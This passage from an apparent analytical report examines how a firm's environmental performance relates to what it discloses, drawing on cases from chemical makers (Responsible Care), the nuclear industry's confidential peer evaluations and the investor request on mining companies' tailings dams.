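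The result about a firm's own record is more convincing, particularly for presentation. Membership of the Toxic 100 accounted for about 40% of the variation in presentation scores, after allowing for industry, and about 19% of the variation in content. A firm that pollutes more may well have more topics to cover, but an effort to make a good impression is a more likely reason for its site's better graphics and navigation. In an earlier study, *Legitimacy and the Internet*, Patten and Crampton (2003) found relatively little negative environmental news on the web pages of 62 American firms, which also suggests that firms were using the pages to look good.

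These firms may have been responding to being on a published list of polluters rather than to their pollution. Cho and Roberts thought the list's visibility would push its members to disclose more in any industry. Comparing firms ranked just inside the top 100 with those just outside it would help separate the two explanations, since both groups pollute about equally but only one is on the list.

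### Large polluters are often large companies

In a study of fifteen chemical companies, environmental rankings depended heavily on the measure used. *Measuring Corporate Environmental Performance* (Delmas and Doctori Blass, 2010) scored each company's reporting on seven criteria, including whether it set clear targets, published actual figures and had an outsider verify them. DuPont ranked first for reporting and Dow second, but when the companies were ranked from lowest to highest releases relative to sales, DuPont came fourteenth and Dow thirteenth. Avon had the lowest releases and Clorox the third lowest, but they ranked twelfth and fourteenth for reporting.

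Across the companies with data, the reporting score had a statistically significant correlation of 0.62 with total pounds released. Dividing releases by sales reduced the correlation to 0.45, which was not statistically significant. Delmas and Doctori Blass suggested that larger firms may have more resources for good reporting. The size explanation would account for part of the link between pollution and disclosure without assuming that firms are concerned about legitimacy.

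However, the statistically insignificant result doesn't show that the link disappears. With so few firms, a measured correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.8. Another of their measures points to a real relationship. Companies whose plants spent more time in breach of environmental rules also had better reporting scores, with a correlation of 0.69. This measure is an average per facility, so it doesn't automatically rise with the number of plants.

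The bigger problem is that the "chemical industry" here includes makers of soap, cosmetics, drugs and plastics. The plastics group, which includes Dow and DuPont, released about seven times as much per unit of sales as the soap and toiletries group, which includes Avon and Clorox. So a comparison meant to hold industry constant is partly a comparison between two industries, and what looks like the effect of a firm's bad record may be the effect of the narrower industry it belongs to. Any study that sorts firms by broad industry codes can have this problem.

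The same question about size arises in Europe. *Environmentally sensitive disclosures and financial performance in a European setting* (Dragomir, 2010) examined 60 of the largest industrial groups in the European Union and found a moderate association between polluting more and disclosing more, but a bigger polluter does not necessarily perform worse for its size.

### Studies in which cleaner firms disclose more

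The best-known opposing result comes from Clarkson and colleagues, who sampled only the five most polluting American industries. They thought earlier researchers had mixed compulsory and voluntary disclosure and used poor scoring methods, so they looked only at voluntary disclosure in environmental and social responsibility reports.

Their scoring index had 95 items, based on the guidelines of the Global Reporting Initiative. They classed 79 as "hard", meaning an outsider could verify them, and 16 as "soft". An emissions figure broken down by plant is hard, while a statement that the company cares about the environment is soft. For each performance indicator, such as energy use, a firm could earn up to six points, with one for giving the data and others for comparing it with past years, the firm's targets or its rivals.

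They then ranked firms within their own industries, which avoids the problem of comparing pounds released per dollar of sales across different industries. The cleaner firms disclosed more, whether cleanliness meant releasing less per dollar of sales or recycling a larger share of waste. Voluntary disclosure theory predicts this result.

But the effect was small. The coefficient on releases was 0.14, so a firm that ranked ten places cleaner than another in its industry would, on average, rank only one or two places higher for disclosure. In his 2013 presentation, Clarkson said that good and poor performers had similar levels of disclosure but that the form differed. The study's press release, Rotman School of Management's *Greenest Companies Disclose the Most* (2007), gave the impression of a much stronger effect, and the "greenest companies" in its headline were the cleaner firms in the five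 dirtiest industries.

Good and poor performers differed more clearly in the kind of disclosure they made. When Clarkson and colleagues divided firms by the share of waste they recycled, soft claims made up 34% of the disclosure score for the good performers and 51% for the poor ones. They took this as evidence that legitimacy theory and related theories still explain what firms say, even if the theories fail to predict how much firms say.

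These percentages are shares of the total score, so a dirty firm can have a higher percentage than a clean one while making fewer soft claims. Suppose a dirty firm scores 10 points, 5 of them soft, and a clean firm scores 30 points, 10 of them soft. The dirty firm's share is 50% and the clean firm's is 33%, yet the clean firm makes twice as many soft claims. The regressions suggest that something like this happened, because cleaner firms scored slightly higher on soft items as well as on hard ones. The poor performers' percentages were high because their reports contained few figures, not because they made unusually many promises.

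Tadros and Magnan (2019), in *How does environmental performance map into environmental disclosure?*, followed 78 firms over 14 years and also found that the better performers disclosed more. They saw little sign that poor performers used disclosure to legitimise themselves. The long period is an advantage over single-year studies, in which one accident can make a normally careful firm look bad.

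Tadros and Magnan, like Clarkson and colleagues, sampled only high-impact industries, so neither study measures how a firm's industry affects what it discloses. It could still be true, given their results, that every oil company publishes more than every furniture maker.

### Whether both sets of findings can be true

Differences between the samples can't fully explain why the two sets of findings conflict. Cho and Roberts also compared clean and dirty firms within high-impact industries, but found that the dirty ones disclosed more.

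The difference in scoring is a better explanation. Suppose a dirty refiner publishes 60 sentences on the environment, 50 of them general commitments and 10 with figures, while a cleaner rival publishes 40 sentences, 20 of them with figures. A researcher who counts sentences will find that the dirty firm discloses more, and one who counts verifiable figures will find that the clean firm does. Cho and Roberts gave a vague sentence on a topic one point, the same as a table of data, whereas most of the items in Clarkson and colleagues' index required something an outsider could check.

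Differences between documents may also contribute. A firm with contaminated land has liabilities to explain in its financial filings but can leave them out of a voluntary report. Document type can't be the whole explanation, because Tadros and Magnan combined annual reports, regulatory filings and sustainability reports and still found more disclosure from firms with better environmental performance.

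*The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, a critical review that shares its main title with Patten's article, starts from the suspicion that inconsistent performance measures explain the contradictory results. Delmas and Doctori Blass give a reason to take this seriously. They sorted their companies into best, middle and worst thirds, and six companies changed category when the measure switched from pounds released to estimated health risk, even though both measures use the same register. A firm could therefore count as a good performer in one study and a bad one in another without having changed anything.

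Both sets of findings can be true if clean firms publish more checkable information while dirty firms cover more topics and put more effort into presentation. They can't both be true of disclosure in general. Neither set supports the strict version of the claim that high-impact firms disclose the same amount whatever their record, because almost every study finds that the record makes some difference.

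In the more recent *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality*, Kim and Cheng studied which subjects poor performers choose to write about, using American firms listed on the New York and Nasdaq exchanges from 2003 to 2016. They sorted environmental topics by hand as material or immaterial, using the standards of the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, which identify the issues likely to affect a company's finances in each industry. For an oil company, for example, spills might be material and office recycling immaterial.

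Poor performers disclosed more immaterial information and less material information than good performers did. Within the immaterial information, they favoured less prominent issues and general commitments not tied to a specific outcome. Kim and Cheng argue that this lets a firm look transparent while limiting the financial damage, and that it is less risky than ordinary greenwashing because the firm can admit to bad news that has little financial effect.

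This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that dirty firms publish more because they have more to report. A refinery with a large cleanup bill has more *material* information than its competitors, so if that idea were right, its material disclosure should rise. However, the standards define materiality from an investor's point of view, and a topic that is immaterial to shareholders may matter a lot to people who live beside the plant. Some of what Kim and Cheng count as a manoeuvre could be an honest response to those residents' concerns.

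Poor performers have a financial motive to keep material facts quiet. According to Clarkson's presentation, investors in the pulp and paper industry between 1989 and 2000 valued the heavier polluters at a discount of about 17% of their market value. Investors also seemed to reward cleaner firms for environmental capital spending, with each extra dollar associated with about $2.70 of market value. For the heavier polluters, the figure was about $0.50, which was not distinguishable from zero. A heavily polluting paper company that publicises its new filters is therefore unlikely to impress shareholders, and is more plausibly addressing regulators or the public.

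Disclosure may work better on that wider audience. The accounting researcher Amy Hageman told PRovoke Media, for *Communications has major impact on environmental reputation*, that "many companies that have the worst performance actually disclose more". She was discussing a study she had worked on, in which firms that disclosed more tended to have better environmental reputations, and disclosure seemed to offset some of the harm from poor performance. If so, voluntary disclosure theory fails here, because it requires outsiders to recognize when a dirty firm's claims are misleading.

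Shared reputation depends on outsiders being unable to tell firms apart, but the Toxics Release Inventory is public, so a clean chemical company could use it to show exactly how much less it releases than its competitors. Very few firms in polluting industries seem to have made comparisons of this kind. Clarkson's presentation has 2003 scores for 92 firms in the five industries, and only one of them compared its energy use with that of its peers or its industry. None did so for greenhouse gases, and by 2006 only three of 103 firms did. Comparable data on energy and greenhouse gases were probably harder to find than data on toxic releases, so the low numbers don't prove that firms were unwilling. But they fit better with companies in the same industry preferring not to criticise one another in public than with clean firms publishing mainly to set themselves apart.

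## Chemical makers and nuclear operators: protecting a shared reputation

If chemical companies share a reputation, an explosion at one company's plant should cost its competitors money even when their own plants are safe. The American chemical industry is a good place to test this, because it has frequent accidents, went through one enormous crisis, and responded with a joint programme. Comparing firms' reports with their own pollution records can't test it, because that doesn't measure how one firm's accident affects the others.

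A gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal in December 1984 killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people, by the estimate Barnett and King use. Union Carbide's chairman called it an issue for the whole industry. He had an obvious reason to say so, but people with less to gain agreed. A Dow executive recalled learning that a company could have the best record in the world and still suffer from another company's accident. Insurers became reluctant to cover anything connected with chemicals, even operations that posed no hazard to the public.

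Favourable opinion of the chemical industry also fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, according to polls cited in King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Industry polls showed that people did not distinguish individual companies from the industry as a whole unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. This is close to the condition Tirole's model requires, since most of the public saw too little of any one company to judge it separately.

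In October 1989 the chemical industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care, a code of conduct that became a condition of membership the following year. It covers pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, customers' use of the products and relations with neighbours. The part on neighbours, which came first, requires plant managers to tell the community about the risks of their operations.

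### What one firm's accident cost the others

Barnett and King looked for spillovers in the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations. They searched newspapers for accidents between 1980 and 2000 and found 359 possible ones, many of them irrelevant, such as ammonia spills on restaurant floors. They dropped these, along with accidents in which nobody was hurt, accidents that coincided with other company news, and Bhopal, which left 92.

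For each accident, they calculated how far every other firm's shares moved over the next five days from the path predicted by the firm's usual relationship with the stock market. If a company's shares normally rise 1.2% when the market rises 1%, but one day rise only 0.5% on the same market gain, the *abnormal return* that day is −0.7%. The five-day figure is the sum of the daily abnormal returns.

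The table shows losses to firms that were not at fault but owned a plant in the narrow industry where the accident happened, such as industrial gases. An average accident in the table is one that injured about 3.5 employees.

| Period | Share of the data | Loss after an average accident | Loss for a firm worth $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Bhopal, 1980–84 | 4% | About 0.3% | $30 million |
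| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care, 1985–89 | 17% | About 1.1% | $110 million |
| After Responsible Care, 1990–2000 | 79% | Negligible | Close to zero |

The firm that had the accident lost about 1.4% over the whole period, or $140 million for a firm of the same value. In the late 1980s, other firms seem to have lost almost as much as a typical firm that had an accident. This pattern is consistent with a shared reputation, where a crisis makes each firm more vulnerable to its rivals' mistakes and a joint programme makes it less vulnerable.

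### How reliable the share-price evidence is

Barnett and King's models explain only 1 to 2% of the variation in these returns. This isn't a serious objection, because many things move share prices over five days, and an accident at another company's plant is rarely the most important. A small effect can still be real, and $110 million is a large loss from another company's accident.

The small number of accidents is a bigger problem. The study has 30,751 observations, each pairing one accident with one firm, but only 4% come from before Bhopal. If each accident was paired with a similar number of firms, the pre-Bhopal figure is based on about four accidents and the figure for the late 1980s on about sixteen.

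The hundreds of observations from one accident also aren't independent. Chemical shares tend to rise and fall together, for example when the price of oil changes, and the calculation removes movements in the whole market but not those in the chemical industry alone. One bad week for chemical shares could therefore look like hundreds of separate spillovers. The published standard errors are almost exactly what you get if you treat all 30,751 observations as independent, so they probably make the differences between periods look more certain than they are.

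The model's estimates also imply, oddly, that after 1989 a chemical firm with no plant in the accident's narrow industry gained about 0.85% in value when a rival had an average accident, or $85 million for the $10 billion firm. A few firms may have gained business from a damaged competitor, but it is hard to believe that most did. More likely, chemical shares did somewhat better than expected in those weeks for unrelated reasons, and some of this is included in the model's estimate for the Responsible Care period.

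Barnett and King checked some other explanations. One was that investors had simply forgotten Bhopal, but the number of days since the disaster did not significantly predict the losses. The results also held after accounting for how recent and how severe the previous accident had been. But Barnett and King could not rule out every other change around 1989, and parts of the programme had begun informally soon after Bhopal, so the periods they compared are not cleanly separated.

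They thought managers feared a much larger accident, and that the market's response to small ones was a useful test of whether Responsible Care worked. They did not claim that losses of this size led the industry to create the programme.

### Why the programme may have reduced the losses

Responsible Care could have protected the industry in several ways, and each should have affected share prices differently:

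- Lobbying or advertising for the industry as a whole would make every accident less harmful to other firms, wherever it happened.
- A badge of quality would shield members from accidents at other firms, because outsiders would think members were safer.
- Better information about members would make accidents at *members' plants* less harmful to every other firm, including firms that had not joined.

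The results fit the last of these best. Before the programme, an accident at a member of the trade association cost other firms about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member. This extra loss disappeared once the programme began. Members were no better protected than non-members from accidents at other firms. After accounting for which firm had the accident, Barnett and King found no significant general benefit to the industry.

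If a member's plant catches fire, competitors that never joined Responsible Care gain as much from the programme as those that did, and membership doesn't help a company if the fire is at a non-member's plant.

Barnett and King argue that information produced this result, because an accident changes people's opinions only if they learn something new from it. Someone who has toured a plant and knows its hazards learns less from a fire there than someone who had never thought about the place. Members ran thousands of plant tours, and the industry expanded an emergency centre that gives responders information about the chemicals in a spill. Barnett and King quote a city manager who was less afraid after visiting an Exxon plant, though he still didn't expect it to be safe all the time.

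They inferred this mechanism from share prices, membership lists and accident reports. They had no record of what each plant told its neighbours, and they did not measure whether members obeyed the outreach code.

Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes interviews that researchers held in 1995 at 16 mid-sized firms about how the firms had put Responsible Care into practice. The firms differed a lot in how seriously they took it, but nearly all had involved employees more in community relations. Many interviewees thought dealing with the community was the programme's whole purpose. So the outreach seems to have happened, although the interviews can't show that it calmed investors.

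A rival explanation is mandatory disclosure. The Toxics Release Inventory began collecting data in 1987, so outsiders were learning more about chemical plants in these years. The inventory applied to non-members too, so it doesn't obviously explain why members' accidents in particular became less harmful. But members tended to operate in dirtier parts of the industry, where outsiders may have learned more from the new figures.

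Unlike the comparison between periods, the comparison between members and non-members holds up when the model allows for differences between individual years. But the published averages imply that only about four of the accidents before 1990 were at non-members, so the finding that members' accidents used to do more harm depends on a very small comparison group. The direction of the result is plausible, but its size could easily be wrong.

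### Why firms join if outsiders benefit too

If members gain no special protection, it is puzzling that firms pay to belong instead of leaving the work to others.

King and Lenox found that the firms that joined the programme were larger, better known and more concentrated in chemicals. A company such as DuPont has so much at stake in the industry's reputation that the programme may be worth paying for even if smaller firms contribute nothing. Barnett and King found that the kinds of firm that tended to join also tended to lose more from other firms' accidents, which supports this explanation.

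Chemical companies also buy heavily from one another, and large ones can press their suppliers to join the programme. Barnett and King consider the evidence for this little more than anecdotal, and they leave open what holds the programme together.

King and Lenox found that the programme's members released more toxic chemicals than other firms of similar size in the same narrow industries. Firms that pollute more are more likely to face lawsuits and campaigns, so they have more to gain from the respectability of membership. The programme may therefore have attracted some of the firms whose conduct most threatened the shared reputation.

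### Whether members polluted less

Responsible Care required firms to keep reducing their waste and releases but didn't say by how much. King and Lenox point out that a firm could meet this requirement by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result and sent it to the association. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any firm for falling short.

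To find out whether this changed anything, King and Lenox followed about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's releases by toxicity, compared them with the amount expected for a plant of that size in the same narrowly defined industry, and combined the results for each company.

Members improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler models they improved more slowly, and the difference was statistically significant. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, members still improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer significant. This stricter test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it has little power to detect an effect in either direction. The results give reason to doubt that the programme cut pollution, but they are too weak to establish that it made pollution worse.

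Toxicity-weighted releases from the industry as a whole did fall by almost half. Improvement sped up after 1989, but mainly among firms outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have directed attention towards non-members, or that members may have reported their releases more accurately in the early years, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

Firms that join Responsible Care may differ from those that don't, which makes it hard to tell how membership itself affects pollution. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to isolate that effect with *instrumental variables*, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins but should not directly affect how much a particular plant pollutes. For a company with several plants, they used the circumstances of its other plants. If local pressure forces Dow to clean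 up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less because it is already doing some of the work, but that pressure should not change what a Dow plant in Louisiana releases. If Louisiana plants whose owners joined for such reasons pollute more than comparable plants, the programme itself is a plausible cause.

An early version of the study, with 2,735 plants, found no reduction in members' pollution per employee. Some versions of the model showed a 7 to 9% increase in air pollution per employee. The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so an increase of this size would cancel three to four years of progress.

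The change between versions suggests that the estimate depends a good deal on the sample and the method. The method also assumes that a company doesn't carry cleaner technology from one plant to another. If Dow's engineers used in Louisiana what they had learned in New Jersey, the comparison would not isolate the effect of membership. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks on this assumption, but these cannot prove it. A cautious reading is that nobody has found good evidence of a reduction, and that an increase is possible.

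An increase would make some sense. Campaigners and regulators may put less pressure on a firm that belongs to a respectable programme, leaving it less reason to spend on filters. King and Lenox call this a smoke screen, since the programme makes careful and careless firms look alike.

### Members may have had fewer accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a better result for safety. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they studied 2,963 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001 and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. They estimate that Responsible Care prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants owned by members, a 69% reduction. They found no significant effect on fatal accidents.

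This evidence is weaker than it looks from the headline number. The main result is significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. In the raw figures, members had more accidents than non-members, at 1.59 and 1.12 a year per 100 plants. The large estimated benefit rests on the assumption that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the programme, almost four times the non-members' actual rate.

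Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also separately analysed the 212 of the 304 accidents that involved process safety or breaches of rules related to the code. They estimate that members would have had 6.70 of these accidents per 100 plants without the programme, which is higher than their estimate for all accidents. This is impossible, so at least one of the two estimates must be far from correct. The programme may well have reduced accidents, but the 69% figure shouldn't be taken literally.

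If the difference between accidents and pollution is real, it is easy to explain. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that preventing accidents takes mostly management attention and saves on liability and insurance, whereas cutting pollution often requires new equipment and brings little return where no rule requires it. Shared reputation may also matter, because an explosion gets into the news and reflects badly on every chemical company, while an unnoticed steady release does not. An industry protecting its reputation would therefore work hardest on preventing accidents, even if routine pollution did more harm.

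### Which industries adopt codes, and who checks them

Chemical makers were unusual in having a code at all. In a 1999 survey, Nash found that only about seven of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States had codes of environmental practice. These associations represented chemical makers, chemical distributors, chemical recyclers, paint makers, oil companies, forestry and paper companies, and textile makers.

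Nash concluded that codes appear in industries that the public and government consider unsafe, untrustworthy or unable to control themselves. Most of these industries sell to other businesses, so people hear about their accidents but rarely see their products. A few large firms often dominate these industries, and they have the money to write a code and the most to lose from a bad reputation.

Drug companies also make chemicals, and Nash cites a study attributing more than 100,000 American deaths a year to drug side effects, but they had no plans for a code. She thinks this is because patients experience the benefits of medicines directly and so regard the industry more favourably. If she is right, an industry that does harm will not adopt a code unless the public also distrusts the industry.

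Textiles are the exception to her account. Textile makers wanted to distinguish American cloth from cheap imports and to please customers such as Gap and Levi's, which had codes of their own, rather than to repair the industry's name. Participation was optional, and only about a third of the association's members took part. This seems to fit voluntary disclosure theory better, in which some firms try to stand out from others.

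Nash also suggests that codes serve mainly to fend off regulation, a different motive from protecting a reputation. The two motives are hard to separate because legislators also want to regulate a distrusted industry. Barnett and King's results can't separate them either, since share prices reflect both reputation and the threat of regulation.

None of these codes gave the public much information about individual firms. Firms in Responsible Care sent their self-assessments to a consultant, who at first reported only combined results to the association. From 1996 the association's board let one of its committees see which firms were lagging. In 2000 the board decided to rank members on parts of the code, but sent the ranking only to them. The one step towards public disclosure came in 1998, when the association began requiring each firm to set at least one performance goal and report its progress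 publicly.

Outside checking also developed slowly. The association introduced voluntary reviews in 1994, and about half its members had gone through one by July 2000. Reviewers checked that a firm had, for example, a written plan for transport accidents, but not that the plan worked. The firm owned the report and decided who could read it. Ford, which wanted its suppliers to meet an international environmental standard, found these reviews inadequate and asked for an independent audit.

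The chemical distributors' association went further by making third-party reviews compulsory and ending the membership of nine companies that refused them, though it would not name the companies. Nash traces this stricter approach to the manufacturers who supplied the distributors and had been auditing them one by one. A supplier can stop doing business with a careless distributor. Trade associations can usually impose only weaker penalties on their members, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

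Responsible Care did not require third-party certification before 2002. The pollution and accident studies use data that end in 2001 or earlier, so they evaluate the programme without this safeguard. They don't measure whether its record has improved since then.

### Nuclear operators kept their evaluations private

The American nuclear industry had its own major accident five years before Bhopal, although it was far less deadly. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Operators created a body in response, and its founding chairman described their shared reputation directly when he said the accident had made them realise that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

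Nuclear operators had good reason to worry after the Three Mile Island accident. A presidential commission concluded that meeting the government's rules was not enough, and recommended that the industry set and enforce higher standards of its own. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015) describes a severe loss of public trust and reports that 97 of the 237 plants ordered between 1965 and 1978 were later cancelled. The accident can't explain all the cancellations, but it left the owners of existing plants with a lot to lose.

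Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979. They gave it significant authority over operations oversight, training and accreditation, and the sharing of experience between plants, according to CISAC's *Self-Regulatory Lessons From the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, which summarizes a talk by Ellis, a former head of the institute. The institute sends teams to evaluate each plant, and around 1990 it did so about once every 17 months.

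The public does not see the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations' evaluations of plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government's safety regulator, had limited access to them, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) by GAO, Congress's auditors. The commission's inspectors at each plant had to read the evaluations, check that they were broadly consistent with their own findings, and make sure the operator had reported any serious safety problem. But they could not take the reports away or use them as the basis for regulatory action.

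The arrangement sometimes reduced what the public learned. When the commission finds a problem that could affect several plants, it can send operators a notice that anyone may read. It issued about 90 such notices a year. Over two years, it decided not to issue about 12 others, or about 6% of the total it would otherwise have sent, because the institute had already warned the operators privately. One case involved badly adjusted relief valves at three plants, a fault that could disable a safety system. GAO recommended that the commission issue the notices regardless.

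The institute's reports have stayed confidential. In its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2019), the NRC withheld them in full after consulting the institute, which regarded them as confidential commercial information.

### What took the place of publicity

Publishing a firm's record can improve its conduct if the record reaches people who can punish the firm. In the nuclear industry, those people already have this information or can get it without publication.

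The operators themselves apply much of the pressure. The institute has no legal power over a plant, so it relies on managers not wanting to look worse than their peers. It also shares the lessons of one plant's mistakes with the others. The best argument for confidentiality is that plant staff may speak more freely to visiting colleagues when they know a newspaper won't print what they say. Embarrassment alone does not seem to have made the chemical association's members cleaner, although the association also believed it was its most effective tool.

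Nuclear operators also face financial pressure because their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, has taken the institute's ratings into account when setting premiums. A poor rating can therefore raise an operator's premiums even if no customer or neighbour ever hears of it.

A regulator that can close a plant backs both. King and Lenox report that the institute has twice shown its assessment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. An operator can't dismiss its peers' criticism as easily when it knows they could go to the regulator. The chemical association's harshest penalty was expulsion. It had not used this penalty, and an expelled firm could have kept making chemicals.

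The nuclear industry also has fewer firms, and regulation has limited competition between them. An operator that privately tells another about an embarrassing fault is unlikely to lose customers as a result, so it risks less than a chemical maker would.

How well the institute has worked is less certain. King and Lenox cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that Ellis and an earlier chief executive of the institute told the commission investigating BP's 2010 oil spill that self-regulation had transformed the industry's safety. But the operators all joined at about the same time, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the government was inspecting the same plants throughout. This makes the evidence weaker than the evidence on Responsible Care, though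 its conclusion is more favourable.

William Reilly, the oil spill commission's co-chair, seems to have thought the regulator was essential. He told Reuters that a similar institute for offshore drilling could fill a gap if it were "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority" (Insurance Journal, *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety*, 2010).

The nuclear case shows that a shared reputation need not lead to public disclosure. Operators believed that one accident could ruin all of them, so they acted together, but they kept their evaluations of one another private. Anyone can read the reports they file with the regulator on events such as shutdowns, but operators file these because the law requires it, not to protect the industry's reputation.

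Chemical makers had a similar fear, but they needed to reassure neighbours, local officials and a hostile public. They offered plant tours and advertising but kept most comparisons between members private. Heavy public disclosure therefore needs some cause beyond a shared reputation, such as a law that requires it or an outside group that can demand the information and punish firms that refuse.

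## Mining companies: disclosure demanded by investors and trade bodies

Mining offers a direct test of whether heavy disclosure depends on an outside group demanding it, because investors once asked hundreds of mining companies the same questions and counted who answered. The questions were about *tailings*, the ground-up rock, water and leftover chemicals that remain after a mine extracts the metal. Companies usually store tailings behind dams. On 25 January 2019 one of these dams collapsed at Vale's iron ore mine near Brumadinho in Brazil, killing about 270 people. Vale is one of the world's largest mining companies. Ten weeks later investors wrote to almost 700 companies, most of them unconnected to Vale, asking for details of every dam they had.

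### What the trade body requires

Some mining companies already had to publish a lot because their trade body required it. The International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM) has 26 company members, which produce about a third of all metals and minerals, according to Miningmx's *ICCM says government policy has tightened the metals cycle*. The ICMM's code is a condition of membership, as Responsible Care was for chemical makers, but it requires far more public reporting.

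Each member of the International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM) must report under the standards of the Global Reporting Initiative and have its sustainability report assured every year (Robertson, 2026, *ICMM's Mining Principles*). The assurance covers whether the company's policies match the council's principles, whether it has identified its main risks, and how it manages and reports on them.

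A second layer of checks applies to about 650 individual mines and plants. Companies assess all their own sites, and third parties then validate a selection, visiting them where necessary. Companies must publish both sets of results, along with the criteria they used to choose sites for outside checking. The council added this layer in 2020, in an update that *ICMM updates responsible mining principles* describes as the first to its principles since 2003.

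A member has to report even if its record is bad, so these rules could produce heavy disclosure that has little to do with a company's own performance. But they bind only 26 companies and can't explain why other mining companies disclose.

### The investors' request

In 2019 there was no public register of the world's tailings dams. After a dam failed at one company they had invested in, investors couldn't tell which of their other holdings had similar dams. The Church of England Pensions Board and the ethics council of the Swedish national pension funds organised a request for mining companies to disclose their dams, and their coalition grew to 112 investors managing $14 trillion.

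The investors gave companies 45 days to publish the answers on their own websites and asked for the signature of the chief executive or board chair, Resources Review reported. According to *Tailings facility disclosures reveal stability risks* (Franks, Stringer and colleagues, 2021), they asked about 20 aspects of each facility, including its coordinates, size, construction method and history. One question asked for information few companies would choose to put in a sustainability report: whether an independent engineer had ever found notable stability concerns, or whether the facility had ever failed to be certified as stable.

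The investors first wrote to 683 companies and later added others. The table shows the position in May 2021, based on figures published by the Church of England.

| Response | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had tailings facilities and disclosed them in full | 114 |
| Had not yet published, or asked for more time | 39 |
| Said they had no tailings facilities | 188 |
| Did not respond, but turned out to have no relevant facilities | 197 |
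| Did not respond, and may have had facilities | 183 |
| Total | 721 |

The first three rows add up to 341 responses, or 47% of the companies contacted. This is a poor measure of openness, because more than half of the companies had no dams to disclose. Of the 336 that had or might have had dams, 114 (34%) disclosed in full.

Of the 50 largest mining companies, 88% responded, compared with 44% of the other companies contacted. Part of this gap arises because small companies more often had no dams and so had less reason to reply. The companies that responded made up 86% of the industry by market value, up from 73% in an earlier count reported by Water Power Magazine, which suggests that repeated requests helped.

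### What the companies disclosed

Franks and colleagues combined answers from 107 companies into a database of 1,743 facilities, 725 of them active. Companies reported a past stability problem at 10% of the facilities, though some of these problems were minor.

The figure was 18.3% for active upstream dams, which operators raise in stages on top of the tailings already stored behind them. That is about twice the rate for active downstream dams, which operators extend outwards. Engineers had argued about upstream dams for years without data on how often they had problems. Franks and colleagues found that differences in age, height, volume, earthquake risk or weather could not account for the higher rate.

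The answers also showed that companies could not produce complete engineering records for 257 facilities. For 501 facilities, they had never formally considered how a catastrophic failure would affect areas downstream. Of those 501, 137 were still in use, nearly a fifth of all active facilities.

The company websites in the American studies, by contrast, contained little bad news. The investors' specific questions seem to have changed what companies published as well as how much. The Brumadinho disaster could also explain the change, since legitimacy theory predicts more disclosure after a disaster. But major dam failures in Canada in 2014 and Brazil in 2015 didn't lead companies to publish data on this scale. The comparison is imperfect because Brumadinho was much deadlier, but it suggests the investors' request made a difference.

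The companies still supplied the answers themselves, and a strict engineer will record more problems than a lenient one. ICMM members generally reported fewer stability problems than other companies, and their dams may really be safer. The true gap could be larger than the reported one, because every listed member answered the letter, while non-members with bad dams could ignore it.

### A global standard, with deadlines

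The investors had also called for a common safety standard. The ICMM, the United Nations Environment Programme and the Principles for Responsible Investment, a UN-backed investor network, set up a review that produced the Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management in August 2020. The standard has 15 principles and 77 requirements, which the ICMM later broke down into 219 criteria for checking a facility, according to Global Mining Review's *ICMM launches resources to support tailings management*.

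The standard classifies facilities by how much harm a failure would do, not how likely it is. ICMM members promised that facilities in the two worst classes, "extreme" and "very high", would conform by August 2023 and all others by August 2025. They also had to disclose the status of each facility. Rio Tinto, for example, published details of 14 facilities in the two worst classes in 2023 and of another 84 facilities in 2025.

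*International Council on Mining and Metals releases tailings progress report* states that 67% of members' 836 facilities conformed fully by the second deadline and 33% conformed partly. Full conformance was over 80% in the two worst classes and between 53% and 65% in the others. So members had concentrated on the most dangerous dams, but some of those still didn't fully conform two years after their deadline. The ICMM acknowledged that the work was taking longer than expected. In *Re-imagining tailings*, a 2026 conference paper by Cartwright, Chavez Matus and colleagues, ICMM staff still gave the August 2025 figure.

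These percentages are calculated from what the companies disclosed about their own facilities. The Global Tailings Management Institute, founded by the same three organisations that convened the review, is supposed to organise independent audits and certification. In January 2022 its backers expected it to start work that year, but it did not launch until January 2025.

The Global Tailings Management Institute was still writing its audit protocols in November 2026, according to an open letter from 14 campaign groups in Earthworks' *Civil Society Calls for Transparency and Independence in the Global Tailings Management Institute* (2026). The groups complained that the institute had cancelled a public feedback session without explanation, and asked it to demonstrate its independence from the industry. Until the audits begin, outsiders have detailed disclosures but no common independent check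 on whether companies act as they report.

### Whether companies outside the trade body disclosed less

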